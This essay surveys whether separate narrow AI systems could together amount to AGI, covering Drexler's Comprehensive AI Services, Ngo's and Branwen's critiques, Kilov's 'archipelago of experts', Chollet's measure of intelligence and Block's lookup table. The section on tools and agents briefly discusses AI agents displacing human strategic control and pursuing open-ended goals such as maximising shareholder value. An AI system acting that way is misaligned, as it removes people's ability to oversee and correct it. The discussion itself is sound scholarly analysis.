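# Can separate narrow AI systems add up to AGI, and how would it be measured?

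## The claim and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do, across many subjects, and can take on new kinds of task without being rebuilt. Its traditional opposite, narrow AI, is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as translating text, predicting protein structures or playing chess. The difference, according to *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, is that a narrow system can excel at its own task but cannot transfer what it learned there to anything else. There is little agreement beyond that contrast, and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes experts in computing, cognitive science, policy and ethics who each mean something different by AGI.

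Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future weapons. It caught on only after about 2002, when the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin as a book title (Goertzel tells the story in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the phrase appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks around the time that the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. "Narrow AI" became the standard name for the single-task systems they wanted to get away from.

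Most writers on AGI imagine a single machine, but some doubt that picture. Narrow systems already outperform people at particular tasks, and enough of them together might amount to AGI even though no single one is general. This idea has two forms that are easy to confuse, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

### The strong and the weak claim

The strong claim is that a large enough set of narrow systems, with no exchange between them, could produce everything AGI would produce. Each system is a silo, meaning it passes no information, goals or results to any other AI system and receives none. The weak claim is that such a set could do this once something connects the systems.

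It is hard to find anyone who defends the strong claim outright. The philosopher Kilov (2026) comes nearest in *Emergence is Overrated*, arguing that millions of specialised modules with no shared principles, "isolated islands" of competence, would count as general intelligence. But even his islands have "tenuous bridges" between them, and his question is what should count as intelligence. He argues that human experts are narrow and brittle too, so if we call them intelligent, we should say the same of such machines. One could accept this and still doubt that the modules would ever complete a task that needs several of them.

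The weak claim has plenty of defenders. Gharbawi (2025), in *The gathering swarm*, a Bank of England staff blog post that gives his own views, suggests that general intelligence might arise from many interacting agents, each specialised in a narrow task. He compares this to ant colonies and to the brain, in which no single neuron is intelligent. These analogies are suggestive, but they involve densely connected parts, so they don't support the strong claim. He also concedes that today's distributed systems lack the agency and intentionality that general intelligence needs. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call their version "patchwork AGI" and say that without the ability to communicate and coordinate, agents "would remain isolated systems" however skilled each one is. They cite as one precedent the engineer Eric Drexler's earlier model of AI as a set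 of task-bounded services.

The weak claim, by contrast, can be too easy to satisfy. If a team of capable people or an already general AI system connects the narrow systems, it is no surprise that the whole can do general work, and the narrow systems deserve only part of the credit. A defender of the weak claim therefore has to say what connects the systems and how much of the intelligence that connecting part supplies.

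### Four degrees of connection

It helps to separate four arrangements, from least to most connected.

1. Isolated systems. Nothing passes between them, and nobody combines their results. Each output is useful on its own or not at all.
2. Systems linked by people. A person carries one system's output to the next, or reads several outputs and makes one plan out of them.
3. Systems linked by software. A program does the carrying. It may be a fixed pipeline, or an orchestrator, meaning a program or agent that splits the work into parts, assigns them to other systems and assembles the results.
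4. One model trained on everything. There are no separate systems left to link, because a single model learned all the tasks together.

*How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the third arrangement with chess. When it was written, ChatGPT often gave illegal chess moves. The post's solution was to leave the chatbot unchanged and have ordinary code send the moves to Stockfish, a dedicated chess program, and relay the answer. The combination plays better than any human, although the chatbot has learned nothing about chess. The post compares the general pattern to a corporation in which a manager contracts tasks out to specialists.

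The first arrangement, in which the systems are isolated, is hard to define because systems can share information without sending each other messages. Ants coordinate this way by following chemical trails that other ants leave, a process that biologists call stigmergy and that Gharbawi cites as a model for distributed AI. Software can do the same by accident. If one firm's pricing system changes a price on a public website, and another firm's forecasting system reads that website every night, the two systems are not silos, even though neither firm arranged for information to pass between them. Isolated systems would have to leave no traces that other systems pick up, which would take some effort to guarantee in an ordinary economy.

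A second, newer complication is that many specialist systems are now built on general-purpose models, which are single trained models that handle many kinds of task. When researchers coined the terms narrow and general AI, almost every working system was narrow. Today's leading systems are general-purpose models, and Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, describe scaling them up as the industry's dominant approach, though they argue against it. To make a specialist, a developer gives a general model instructions, tools and a fixed way of working for one domain. Tomašev and colleagues observe that this can reduce the agent's ability elsewhere, making it a specialist in practice. The claim that narrow systems could add up to AGI therefore has to cover both specialised models and specialised agents built on general ones.

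A legal agent and a medical agent that never communicate are still connected if they run on the same general model. That model learned law and medicine together, so the fourth kind of connection was in place before either agent existed. If a collection of such agents did everything expected of AGI, the result would only weakly support the strong claim, since the generality might all come from the shared model. A collection of separately trained specialists would be a much clearer test because it lacks this connection.

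### Coverage and composition

A hypothetical firm sells kitchenware and owns three AI systems. One translates text, one forecasts demand and one schedules deliveries. Each is as good at its task as a competent employee.

Coverage is the share of tasks on a list for which at least one system in a collection is good enough. If the list consists of translation, forecasting and scheduling, a firm with a good enough system for each has full coverage, three out of three.

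Composition means joining several abilities to finish a piece of work that none of them can finish alone. Suppose the firm decides to open a shop abroad. The forecaster needs figures from trade reports and customer surveys in another language, so these have to be translated first. The scheduler then needs the forecast to work out how many vans to send. But the schedule can also change the forecast. If the route allows only one delivery a week, the shop must either hold more stock or sell less than projected, and someone has to redo the forecast. With full coverage but no composition, the firm would have a correct translation, forecast and schedule but couldn't combine them to open the shop.

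Suppose the new country also requires a safety label on pans. Checking the labelling rules is then a fourth task, and it falls outside what each of the three systems does, because nobody gave any of them the goal of opening a shop. Someone has to notice this task, and when they do, the firm's coverage drops from three out of three to three out of four, although none of its systems has changed. A coverage figure therefore depends on who wrote the list of tasks, and for a new kind of project nobody has the complete list at the start.

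The simplest reply for a defender of the strong claim is to add another narrow system that lists the steps needed to open a shop. But if that system is a silo, its list reaches no other system, and if somebody uses the list to direct the other systems, the arrangement is no longer isolated. A better reply is that much valuable work doesn't require combining the systems' outputs. Kilov mentions a module that diagnoses retinal diseases, and a correct diagnosis is useful even if no other system uses it. To the extent that people want AGI for a long series of separate requests, coverage might be nearly enough.

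Developers could instead train a silo for each joint job, so that "opening kitchenware shops abroad" becomes one narrow task and the composition happens inside a single system. That would work for joint jobs that are common and known in advance, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Three basic tasks can combine in four ways (three pairs and one set of three), and thirty can combine in more than a billion, even ignoring the order of the steps. Nearly all of those combinations are not jobs anybody wants done, so the total alone is weak evidence against the strong claim. But the claim does require the useful combinations to be few and stable enough for someone to build a system for each, which depends on the nature of work as much as on AI.

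For the weak claim, it matters who or what notices the labelling rule. If people link the systems, a manager notices it. If a fixed pipeline links them, the rule gets checked only if the designer thought of it, so a person noticed it earlier. If the link is an orchestrator that works out for itself which tasks a new project involves, the software notices it. But that ability is a large part of what people have always meant by generality. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes levels of AGI, treats learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help as prerequisites for a general system. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) says that when the context changes a little, a person typically has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow AI system. A shop in a new country is one such change of context.

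The forum post suggests that the connector may not need to be very clever, since the manager of an engineering team need not be smarter than the engineers. That seems right about depth of expertise, but it doesn't settle how broad the connector's knowledge must be, because even a manager who is worse than every engineer at engineering must understand each one's role and see what is missing. Belova and colleagues propose replacing giant general models with "societies" of small expert models, but even their design uses a general-purpose language model, though a lightweight one, to split up a question and send the parts to the experts.

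### Capability, outcome and the unit of measurement

Whether a collection of systems has reached AGI also depends on what one measures. A capability-based measure tests what a system can do under set conditions. An outcome-based measure tracks effects in the world, such as work delivered, profit, jobs or economic growth.

Morris and colleagues argue that a system should count as AGI if it can be shown to perform the required tasks at the required level, whether or not anyone uses it. For example, a definition based on how much human work machines have replaced cannot be met until they are deployed, whereas one based on how much they could replace needs only a demonstration. They reason that law, ethics and social resistance can all keep a capable system from being of economic use, and that such obstacles should not lower a measure of AI.

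Outcomes are worth looking at because tests can leave out the hard part, which is combining the systems' work. In the kitchenware firm, a reviewer could check the translations, compare last year's forecasts with last year's sales and count the miles on the delivery routes. All three systems would pass, even though the firm cannot open a shop with them. An open shop with customers in it is better evidence that the work was combined, but poor evidence of who combined it. If a manager spent six months carrying results from one system to another and found the labelling rule herself, much of the general intelligence behind the shop was hers. Outcomes can also understate what the systems can do, since the landlord might refuse the lease for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

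Both kinds of measure therefore require deciding what to score as a single unit. The unit could be a model, a model with its harness (the software that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts), a collection of systems, or a whole economy. A capability test with too small a unit can miss a collection that works well together, which is Gharbawi's worry about benchmarks for individual agents. Outcome measures tend to use too large a unit, because profit and growth are measured for firms and countries, which include people as well as machines.

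Existing definitions often leave unclear whether AGI must be a single system or can be a collection. *A Definition of AGI* is one of the clearer ones. It requires "an AI" that matches a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency, so it scores one system at a time. OpenAI's charter instead refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural could mean that each system must outperform people at most such work, which rules out narrow systems, or that the systems must do so together, which a large enough collection of specialists might manage. The word "autonomous" counts against a collection that needs people to link it, but it does not decide between the two readings. Gubrud's 1997 paper is similarly ambiguous. He wrote of "AI systems" usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human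 intelligence, and he cared about whether they could replace human brains in those tasks. But he also required that they reason with general knowledge, which a narrow system such as a delivery scheduler does not do.

Morris and colleagues' classification contains a similar odd case. They sort systems into narrow and general, and they list Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, as a general system that involves no AI. Mechanical Turk is general only if the website and its workers count as one system, because the website alone can do very little and each worker has the ordinary limits of a person. If people behind a website can count as one general system, it is fair to ask why narrow AI systems behind an orchestrator should not. One answer is that each worker, unlike a narrow AI system, was already general.

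## Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler's book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops a version of the weak claim. It responds to a picture of advanced AI familiar from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a single agent with its own goals improves itself until it outdoes people at everything. Drexler thought AI would instead keep developing as it already was, with researchers producing one product after another, each for a particular job. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

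### Services, and the service of making more of them

In this model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services are bounded, meaning that each one delivers a limited result with limited time and resources. Drexler's main example is translation, where a system takes in one text and returns another, which completes the task.

A service can be narrow in what it does and very broad in what it knows. Drexler expects the best AI translators to draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and to use all of it for translating. This breadth makes his model more plausible, but it also means that the translator is already general in one ordinary sense of the word, far more so than a chess program.

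Drexler separates learning from competence to explain how a set of bounded services could be general. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems. The two abilities nearly always go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that works without learning anything more. A set of these fixed services can still be general if some part of it can develop new services.

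Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He treats developing new services as a service itself, and he says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. He reasons that no single service needs every competence (a system that drives a car needn't prove theorems), and that meeting new demands requires only a general ability to add competences. He calls the collection of services "asymptotically comprehensive", meaning that its coverage keeps growing towards completeness but never has to include everything at once.

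Coverage is the share of tasks a collection can do at one moment, so it doesn't measure the ability to add new services. Two collections could have the same coverage today even if one can add a missing service in an afternoon and the other can't add it at all. Only the first is general in Drexler's sense. Testers would have to decide how long a collection may take to respond to an unfamiliar task. If building the new service takes six months, it seems odd to say that the collection could already do the task.

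The service of developing services would come from automating AI research. Drexler argues that if advances in AI can eventually automate any human task, they can eventually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Designing a training method, building a benchmark and designing a chip are different jobs, and none requires a system that can do everything. By 2019 researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and training settings, although people still had to define what the programs searched through. Drexler expected this dependence on human insight to last for some time. AI systems could still help develop better AI systems without any one system rebuilding itself, much as the machine-tool industry uses its tools to make better ones.

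The argument shows that full automation, if it is possible at all, doesn't require a single general agent. Most of Drexler's critics have concentrated on whether separate services are the cheaper or faster way to achieve it, which the argument doesn't establish.

### How the services would meet a new request

Drexler describes the parts of the process in different places. We can see roughly how they fit together by applying them to the kitchenware firm, whose three systems could not check a foreign rule about safety labels on pans.

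1. **Interpreting the request.** A manager asks in ordinary language for a check on the labels. One service works out what she means and puts questions to her. Another, trained to predict what people approve of, supplies limits, such as keeping unreleased designs confidential. The two have to exchange results to produce one description of the task.
2. **Looking for an existing service.** Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, with each service as a tile covering part of it. A program can represent the task and every available service as long lists of numbers, and pick the service whose numbers are closest. It therefore needs information about all the services.
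3. **Passing the task to a developer.** Suppose no tile covers label checking. Services that build other services are large tiles, which cover many tasks but take longer to produce a first result and need a fuller specification. The task description now passes to one of them.
4. **Building.** The development service combines existing components, perhaps one that reads images and one that translates, and trains the combination on examples of good and bad labels. The results of earlier projects enter the new one here.
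5. **Testing.** Separate services look for faults in the design, and their findings go back to the builder. Drexler wants the testers to be independent of the builder, so this exchange is deliberately limited.
6. **Running.** The finished checker is a fixed product. It sends the foreign rules to the translator, gets them back in a language it can use, and returns a verdict to the manager or to a coordinating service.
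7. **Upgrading.** Errors from every firm that uses the checker go to a central developer, which trains a better version.

Drexler uses self-driving cars as his model for the last step. Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and pooling their driving experience. If *N* cars contribute to the same training, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and each car's share of the training cost falls to 1/*N*.

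Services exchange information at every step, but Drexler expects most information to stay within each specialism. He predicts that complex services will be "neither atomized nor monolithic", which can fairly be described as loosely connected. Chemists, accountants and engineers can train separately because little of what one group learns depends on the others, and a person who runs a chemical plant needs only a small part of what each of them knows. The independent testers are the most isolated, but they still have to report their findings.

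Drexler therefore doesn't support the strong claim. CAIS is a version of the weak claim, unusual in that other services connect the systems. These services match tasks to systems, coordinate the work and give the user a single interface. A customer might see no difference between a complete set of services and a single AGI. If we score the whole collection, a complete CAIS is AGI more or less by definition, but scoring each service separately might never reveal a general system.

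In the steps above, though, it was the manager who noticed that the labels needed checking. Drexler's list of possible components includes consulting services that propose new products and services. One of those might have suggested the check, but it would need the same breadth as an orchestrator that spots missing tasks.

### Tools, agents and the person in the middle

The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued that "tool" AIs, which only answer or advise, will lose out to "agent" AIs, which choose and carry out actions. An agent can act without waiting for a person, and it can improve its own thinking by choosing, for example, what to learn next. If that is right, a world of narrow AI services would be unstable, because anyone who switched to agents would gain an advantage.

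Drexler can accept part of this, since services may be agents. A self-driving car, for example, acts in the world but performs a bounded task. He rejects the need for a single agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals. Separate development services can make the improvements such an agent would make to itself, using experience from thousands of copies of a system. That seems a good answer to the claim that agents learn better.

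The delay caused by human decision-making is a harder problem for Drexler. He argues that competition may favour giving AI control of quick tactical decisions, but that people have time to compare options in strategic decisions and good reasons to keep making them. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubts that people would keep control of strategy for long. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Ngo asks why a company would keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI proposes or on the way another carries it out. He expects firms to merge their narrow systems into one that decides and acts, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

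Drexler claims that we could have general capabilities without AGI agents, which he says "offer no compelling value". But he also thinks people will probably build such agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to. His claim is therefore compatible with Branwen being right that people will build them.

### One trained system or many parts

In end-to-end training, a single network learns a whole job, from raw input to final output, without engineers dividing it into stages. An older speech recognition system might have one part that identifies sounds and another that assembles them into words. An end-to-end system learns from recordings and transcripts, and develops whatever internal stages help.

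Ngo observes that divisions found by training were already beating hand-designed ones on the fairly simple tasks of the time. He thinks this is because people don't understand how the best cognitive structures work, so a division that people have to specify, or even just understand, will usually be worse than one found by training. He doesn't object to an AGI with parts, but CAIS needs each part to perform a known task. Otherwise we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the label would be uninformative.

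Drexler responds by asking what inputs and outputs a system trained end to end to converse, drive and do AI research would have, and what score could train it to do all three well. He also argues that separate components can learn things that training on one task would miss. For example, a driving system would rarely see a child chasing a ball on the road, though this is common in playgrounds, so it would benefit from a component that had learned about people in many settings.

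Some of Drexler's evidence for specialisation arguably supports the other side. He cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks, chosen from thousands. During training, these networks specialised in different features of language. The system shows that dividing up the work is useful, but nobody decided in advance what each network should do, and the networks were all trained together inside one model. This is the fourth arrangement from the previous section, one model trained on everything, and it fits Ngo's view of where useful divisions come from.

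Ngo's other argument is that people use mostly the same mental faculties for very different tasks. If many AI services need similar faculties, building them once, in a single system, would take fewer resources, and fewer still if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. The firm could then skip most of the seven steps above and explain the labelling rule to the system it already had.

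The safety researcher Rohin Shah has defended a position in between. He argues that for a difficult task, a structured set of components tends to work first because it needs less data and computing power. As both become more plentiful, a single trained system overtakes it on that task, and people use structured sets to attempt harder ones. If Shah is right, Drexler's model could describe the most ambitious uses of AI at any given time but no longer describe those same uses a few years later.

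Drexler answers that whatever joins abilities inside one agent could also join separate services. The services could pass each other lists of numbers that no person can read, and developers could train them together on jobs they often share, which would probably improve their performance. But services that train together and exchange unreadable data are on their way to becoming one model, and it gets harder to tell what information each one holds and what it does. Relying more on this answer therefore makes Drexler's model more like the single-agent model he set out to replace.

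### Work that needs the whole problem in view

Some tasks may not divide well. Ngo gives his own essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. The kitchenware firm had a milder version of this problem when the delivery schedule forced a change in the sales forecast.

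Ngo thinks an overseer that combined services for any task it was given would need a broad understanding of the world. It would also have to follow complicated plans for as long as they took, so it is hard to see how its work could be bounded in time. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, they disagree about how well it would compete with a single system.

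In a simple version, one service spends an hour writing a plan, and another reads the plan and carries out the next step. Both jobs are short and bounded, and the written plan passes the problem from one service to the other. This might work quite well, but the planner has to understand the entire project during its hour. The time limit doesn't make the planner narrow, so most of the system's generality is now in the planner.

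Drexler argues that a single AGI would need the same coordination that separate services need, and that hiding it inside one system doesn't explain how it works. This is true, and it is a useful reason not to assume that a single system is simpler. It doesn't settle whether coordination is easier to build between services or inside one system.

### What happened next

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. The models that followed count against one of his expectations, because a single trained model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler had written that it was difficult to imagine what generalisation by a single system could even mean across the full range of human knowledge. Training a network to predict the next piece of text and then refining it also answered his challenge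 about inputs, outputs and a score, at least for work that people do in text.

Drexler has acknowledged much of this. In 2023 he thought his abstract model still fitted events quite well, but said he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas with language models, one general technology provided many of them. He also accepted that language models had significantly weakened, though not destroyed, his argument that general agents are more complicated to build, and that such agents looked easier to reach than he had thought.

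Ngo's argument about shared abilities describes today's general models well. They reuse what they learned across very different tasks, and they can often take on a new one from an explanation and a few examples. He was less accurate about the order of events. He sympathised with Drexler's view that AI services would replace people in most difficult mental jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. That could still happen, since today's models may not count as superhuman AGI. But much of the generality arrived before most of the services, and developers then built services from it.

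Drexler was closer to right about how companies would develop and sell AI. They typically train a model centrally, release a fixed version and adapt it to bounded jobs. They also use language models to produce training data for other models and to grade their answers, so AI speeds up AI development without any system rewriting itself, as he said it could. However, the models doing this work are usually general, whereas he pictured a range of specialised tools. Branwen was also partly right, because developers have turned the same general models into agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

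In his later writing, Drexler prefers the term "open agencies", in which different systems propose plans, criticise them and carry them out, and the pattern of delegation stays fairly stable. He now stresses that general capabilities can support focused roles. Open agencies keep the division of labour from CAIS but no longer require the systems to be narrow. The kitchenware firm's label checker would today probably be a general model with a page of instructions and a copy of the foreign rules. The same model could translate the customer surveys if given different instructions.

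## The archipelago of experts: isolated specialists as general intelligence

In March 2026, the philosopher Kilov proposed an "archipelago of experts", a collection of specialised modules. These modules would need to exchange much less information than Drexler's services, which do so at almost every step. Kilov was replying to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which treats common principles as the mark of intelligence.

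### More with less, and more with more

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is very capable and contains several clever methods for arithmetic, but it can't draw an analogy between two methods or adapt one to a new job. Intelligence in their sense means solving many kinds of problem with a few compact ideas. Their example is the inverse square law, by which an effect falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. Physicists use it for gravity, electric charge and sound.

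They call this doing "more with less". The alternative is "more with more", where every new ability needs its own new stock of ideas. They write that a gifted mathematician is clearly not just a "vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and usually has rather poor ones. Kilov takes the phrase as a description of language models. In context it describes what a mathematician is not, although the paper's view of language models is close to the one he attributes to it. According to the paper, language models have at best shown capability so far.

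Kilov replies that most human experts would fail this test too. His argument can be laid out in five steps.

1. Human expertise consists mostly of large stores of patterns from one domain. It transfers poorly to other domains, and even to unusual cases within its own.
2. We regard human expertise as genuine intelligence.
3. If we call something intelligence in people, consistency requires us to call it intelligence in machines that work in a similar way.
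4. A collection of millions of specialised AI modules would work in a similar way.
5. Such a collection would therefore be a general intelligence.

The first step is a claim about psychology, and he spends most of the paper defending it.

### How well people transfer what they know

His best-known evidence comes from Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up only there.

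Before seeing this problem, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines under the roads will explode if a large force passes, so he sends small groups of soldiers down different roads to arrive at the same time. In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly to test their recall. Fifteen of them then tried the tumour problem with no hint that the stories might help, and only 3 found the solution. Two of them gave an incomplete version and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the analogy.

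The other 12 students were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, but not which one. Eleven of them solved the problem. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well. In the earlier experiments, fewer than 10% of students found the solution without a story.

Students did better in a later experiment, where they memorised only the general's story. After reading the story, 41% of one group and 35% of another solved the problem unprompted. Kilov gives a range of 35–43%, but the upper figure pools the two groups and includes two students who solved the problem before reading the story. Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising from a single problem and a handful of stories.

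These results support Kilov's claim that people rarely notice distant analogies, but students could use one when given a hint. Psychologists have also tried to make these analogies easier to notice. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe a procedure in which students read a second story, about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw buckets of water at once, and write down what the two stories have in common. The comparison is meant to draw out the abstract idea behind both. Students who made such comparisons applied the idea without a hint in some experiments but not in others.

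People can notice an analogy and still fail to apply it. In *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, Novick and Holyoak (1991) gave college students a worked problem and then several analogous ones, with hints designed to remove particular difficulties. By Kilov's account, the worked problem was about buying plants for a garden, and the later ones were about arranging a band and packing cookies. All of them involved finding a lowest common multiple. Even when students knew exactly which numbers corresponded, only 50–68% succeeded. Kilov calls this surprisingly low, but he doesn't report how many would have succeeded without the worked problem, so it is hard to tell how much they transferred from it.

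He concludes that people need to know about a subject both to recognise an analogy and to apply it. In his view, someone who seems to reason from general principles has usually learned a lot about each domain separately.

### Surgeons, chess players and accountants

Kilov argues that experts are often narrower than students. He cites Van Sickle and colleagues, who tested surgeons on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery. The surgeons' scores did not correlate with their years of practice or with the number of such operations they had done. Only earlier experience with that simulator predicted the scores. Kilov takes this to show how closely surgical skill fits its task, but it could also mean that the simulator is a poor imitation of surgery. He also mentions a study by Park and colleagues in which simulator scores were poor predictors of performance on patients, which fits either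 explanation.

The chess evidence is stronger. Chase and Simon found in 1973 that experts remember positions from real games much better than other people, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Experts can also be too quick to see a familiar pattern. In the studies Kilov describes, players solved four puzzles with the same idea, then saw a fifth that could be solved the same way but had a better solution. The experts reused the old idea, while less experienced players found the better one.

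Rule changes can cause similar trouble. Sternberg and Frensch altered the rules of bridge and found that the more expert players had more difficulty adapting. In a study by Marchant and colleagues, experienced accountants struggled more than novices to apply a new tax law that replaced an old one.

Kilov accepts that some experts do transfer ideas between fields, and he counts the inverse square law as a real case. But he thinks luck explains much of the rest. He favours a theory of creativity in which people produce many ideas without knowing which are good, then keep the few that work. A scientist with several breakthroughs might just have been lucky, among thousands who tried. He compares this to ten thousand people each tossing a coin twenty times, and says about ten of them will get fifteen or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which if anything strengthens his point.

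Taken together, this is fairly good evidence that finished expertise is narrow. It says much less about how people become experts.

### Skill and the ability to learn

Narrow human experts share a general ability to learn, which a set of narrow modules may lack. The surgeon whose experience helps her little on a simulator once knew no surgery, and she learned it with the same brain that had learned to read and perhaps to drive. The bridge experts adapted badly to the new rules, but nobody had to rebuild them before they could play.

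*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks. The measure of intelligence accounts for what the system started with, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. Two systems with equal skill can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a few examples to learn the task and the other needed millions.

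Chess shows why this matters for Kilov's third and fourth steps. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used that ability to learn other things. The same inference fails for a chess program because its engineers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by building in their own knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

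He illustrates this with a program that stores a huge table of situations, each paired with an action. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one and copies the action. With enough data, such a program could master any video game, but more data would never improve its ability to handle anything outside the game. Kilov may be right that an expert and a module both rely on stored patterns, but they could still differ in how they acquired them.

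Kilov's conclusion also doesn't follow directly from his second step. We may call a surgeon's skill intelligence, but we don't call it *general* intelligence. The word "general" must refer either to the surgeon's ability to learn other things or to the number of skills in the collection. Kilov relies on the number of skills, so his conclusion depends on how broad a range the collection covers.

Krakauer and colleagues would emphasize learning. They describe intelligence as a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly and with little effort, and they cite Chollet for a similar view. In one of their examples, an experiment had people and monkeys learn sets of associations between symbols. Both could learn the hidden structure by trial and error, and their brains came to represent it similarly, but people could also learn it within minutes from spoken instructions. This ability is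 hard to explain as the slow accumulation of patterns, and evidence about brittle experts doesn't address it.

When a tax law changes, experienced accountants apply the new one badly at first, then read about it and improve. A tax module trained on the old law keeps giving the old answers until a developer retrains it. The module lacks what Chollet calls "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. He points out that the assessment changes if the developer counts as part of the system. A collection of modules can adapt to the new law only with its developers' help.

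Kilov has some good replies, one of which is that Chollet's definition is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. For example, it would be odd to call Drexler's expert, who can no longer form new memories, unintelligent while she is still solving hard problems.

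Kilov could also say that human generality has limits of its own. Chollet agrees, and compares the mind to the human body, which can climb Everest and swim across lakes but is unfit for most of the universe. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. If human intelligence is only general within a certain range, a large enough archipelago might cover the same range. Kilov already explains the apparent flexibility of experts in this way, arguing that they have met so many variations that few cases are new to them.

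These replies make it hard to deny that the modules have some intelligence. They give weaker support to the claim that the collection is general, because new tasks, such as the new tax law, keep arising. Like Kilov, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities, but it does not reach his conclusion. It judges AI by how quickly and efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's definition, take a similar approach.

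### Who picks the module

Even for familiar tasks, something has to decide which module gets a request. Kilov says little about this, or about what the "tenuous bridges" between his islands would carry. He allows that the collection might have some organising principle, as long as it needn't be intelligent in the sense he is arguing against. He probably means that the modules share no theories and no common way of representing the world, but may still pass results to each other. If so, they aren't silos, and even Kilov is defending a version of the weak claim.

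For routine requests, the bridges could be quite simple. A program could use the file type to send eye scans to the retinal disease module and contracts to the legal one. The tumour problem is harder. Suppose one module covers medicine and another covers military history. A program that sorts requests by topic will send the problem to the medical module, but the useful idea is in the military one, so the doctor gets no answer even if both modules are excellent.

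Only 3 of the 15 students managed this without a hint, so Kilov could fairly reply that people are bad at it too. But after a vague hint, 11 of the other 12 searched their memories, found the right story among three and worked out how it applied to rays. To benefit from the same hint, the archipelago would need a part that could search the knowledge in every module and adapt what it found. That part would be doing much of what Krakauer and colleagues mean by intelligence.

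Another way out is to put all the islands inside one model. Kilov suggests that today's language models already work as vast collections of specialised patterns. Krakauer and colleagues discuss some evidence that fits this, from a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that the model had formed an internal picture of the board, which looked like a compact general idea, but a later analysis suggested that the picture was a large "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. If language models are similar, a single model could be an archipelago internally. But training would have joined the islands, so this would be the most connected of the four arrangements and would not support the strong claim.

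### Block's lookup table

An older thought experiment, from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), tests whether a large enough store of ready-made competence could count as intelligence. Block imagines a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line.

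The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

Nobody could build the machine, because there are about 10<sup>716</sup> possible opening messages of 500 characters, even using only the letters of the alphabet and spaces. Kilov's modules are also better than a list, because a module for retinal disease can diagnose eyes that its developers have never seen. Block's verdict therefore doesn't apply directly to them, but his question about whose intelligence is on display still does, particularly if developers chose every task, collected the examples and decided how the modules fit together.

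Block's critics have asked what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine, which is close to what Kilov argues. Block replies that he isn't sure. If "intelligence" refers to whatever human minds do, he would have to call the machine intelligent. But he thinks common sense and psychology both show that people work differently. Kilov's evidence makes human experts look somewhat more like the machine, but chess masters can still play well in positions they have never seen, and they learned their patterns themselves.

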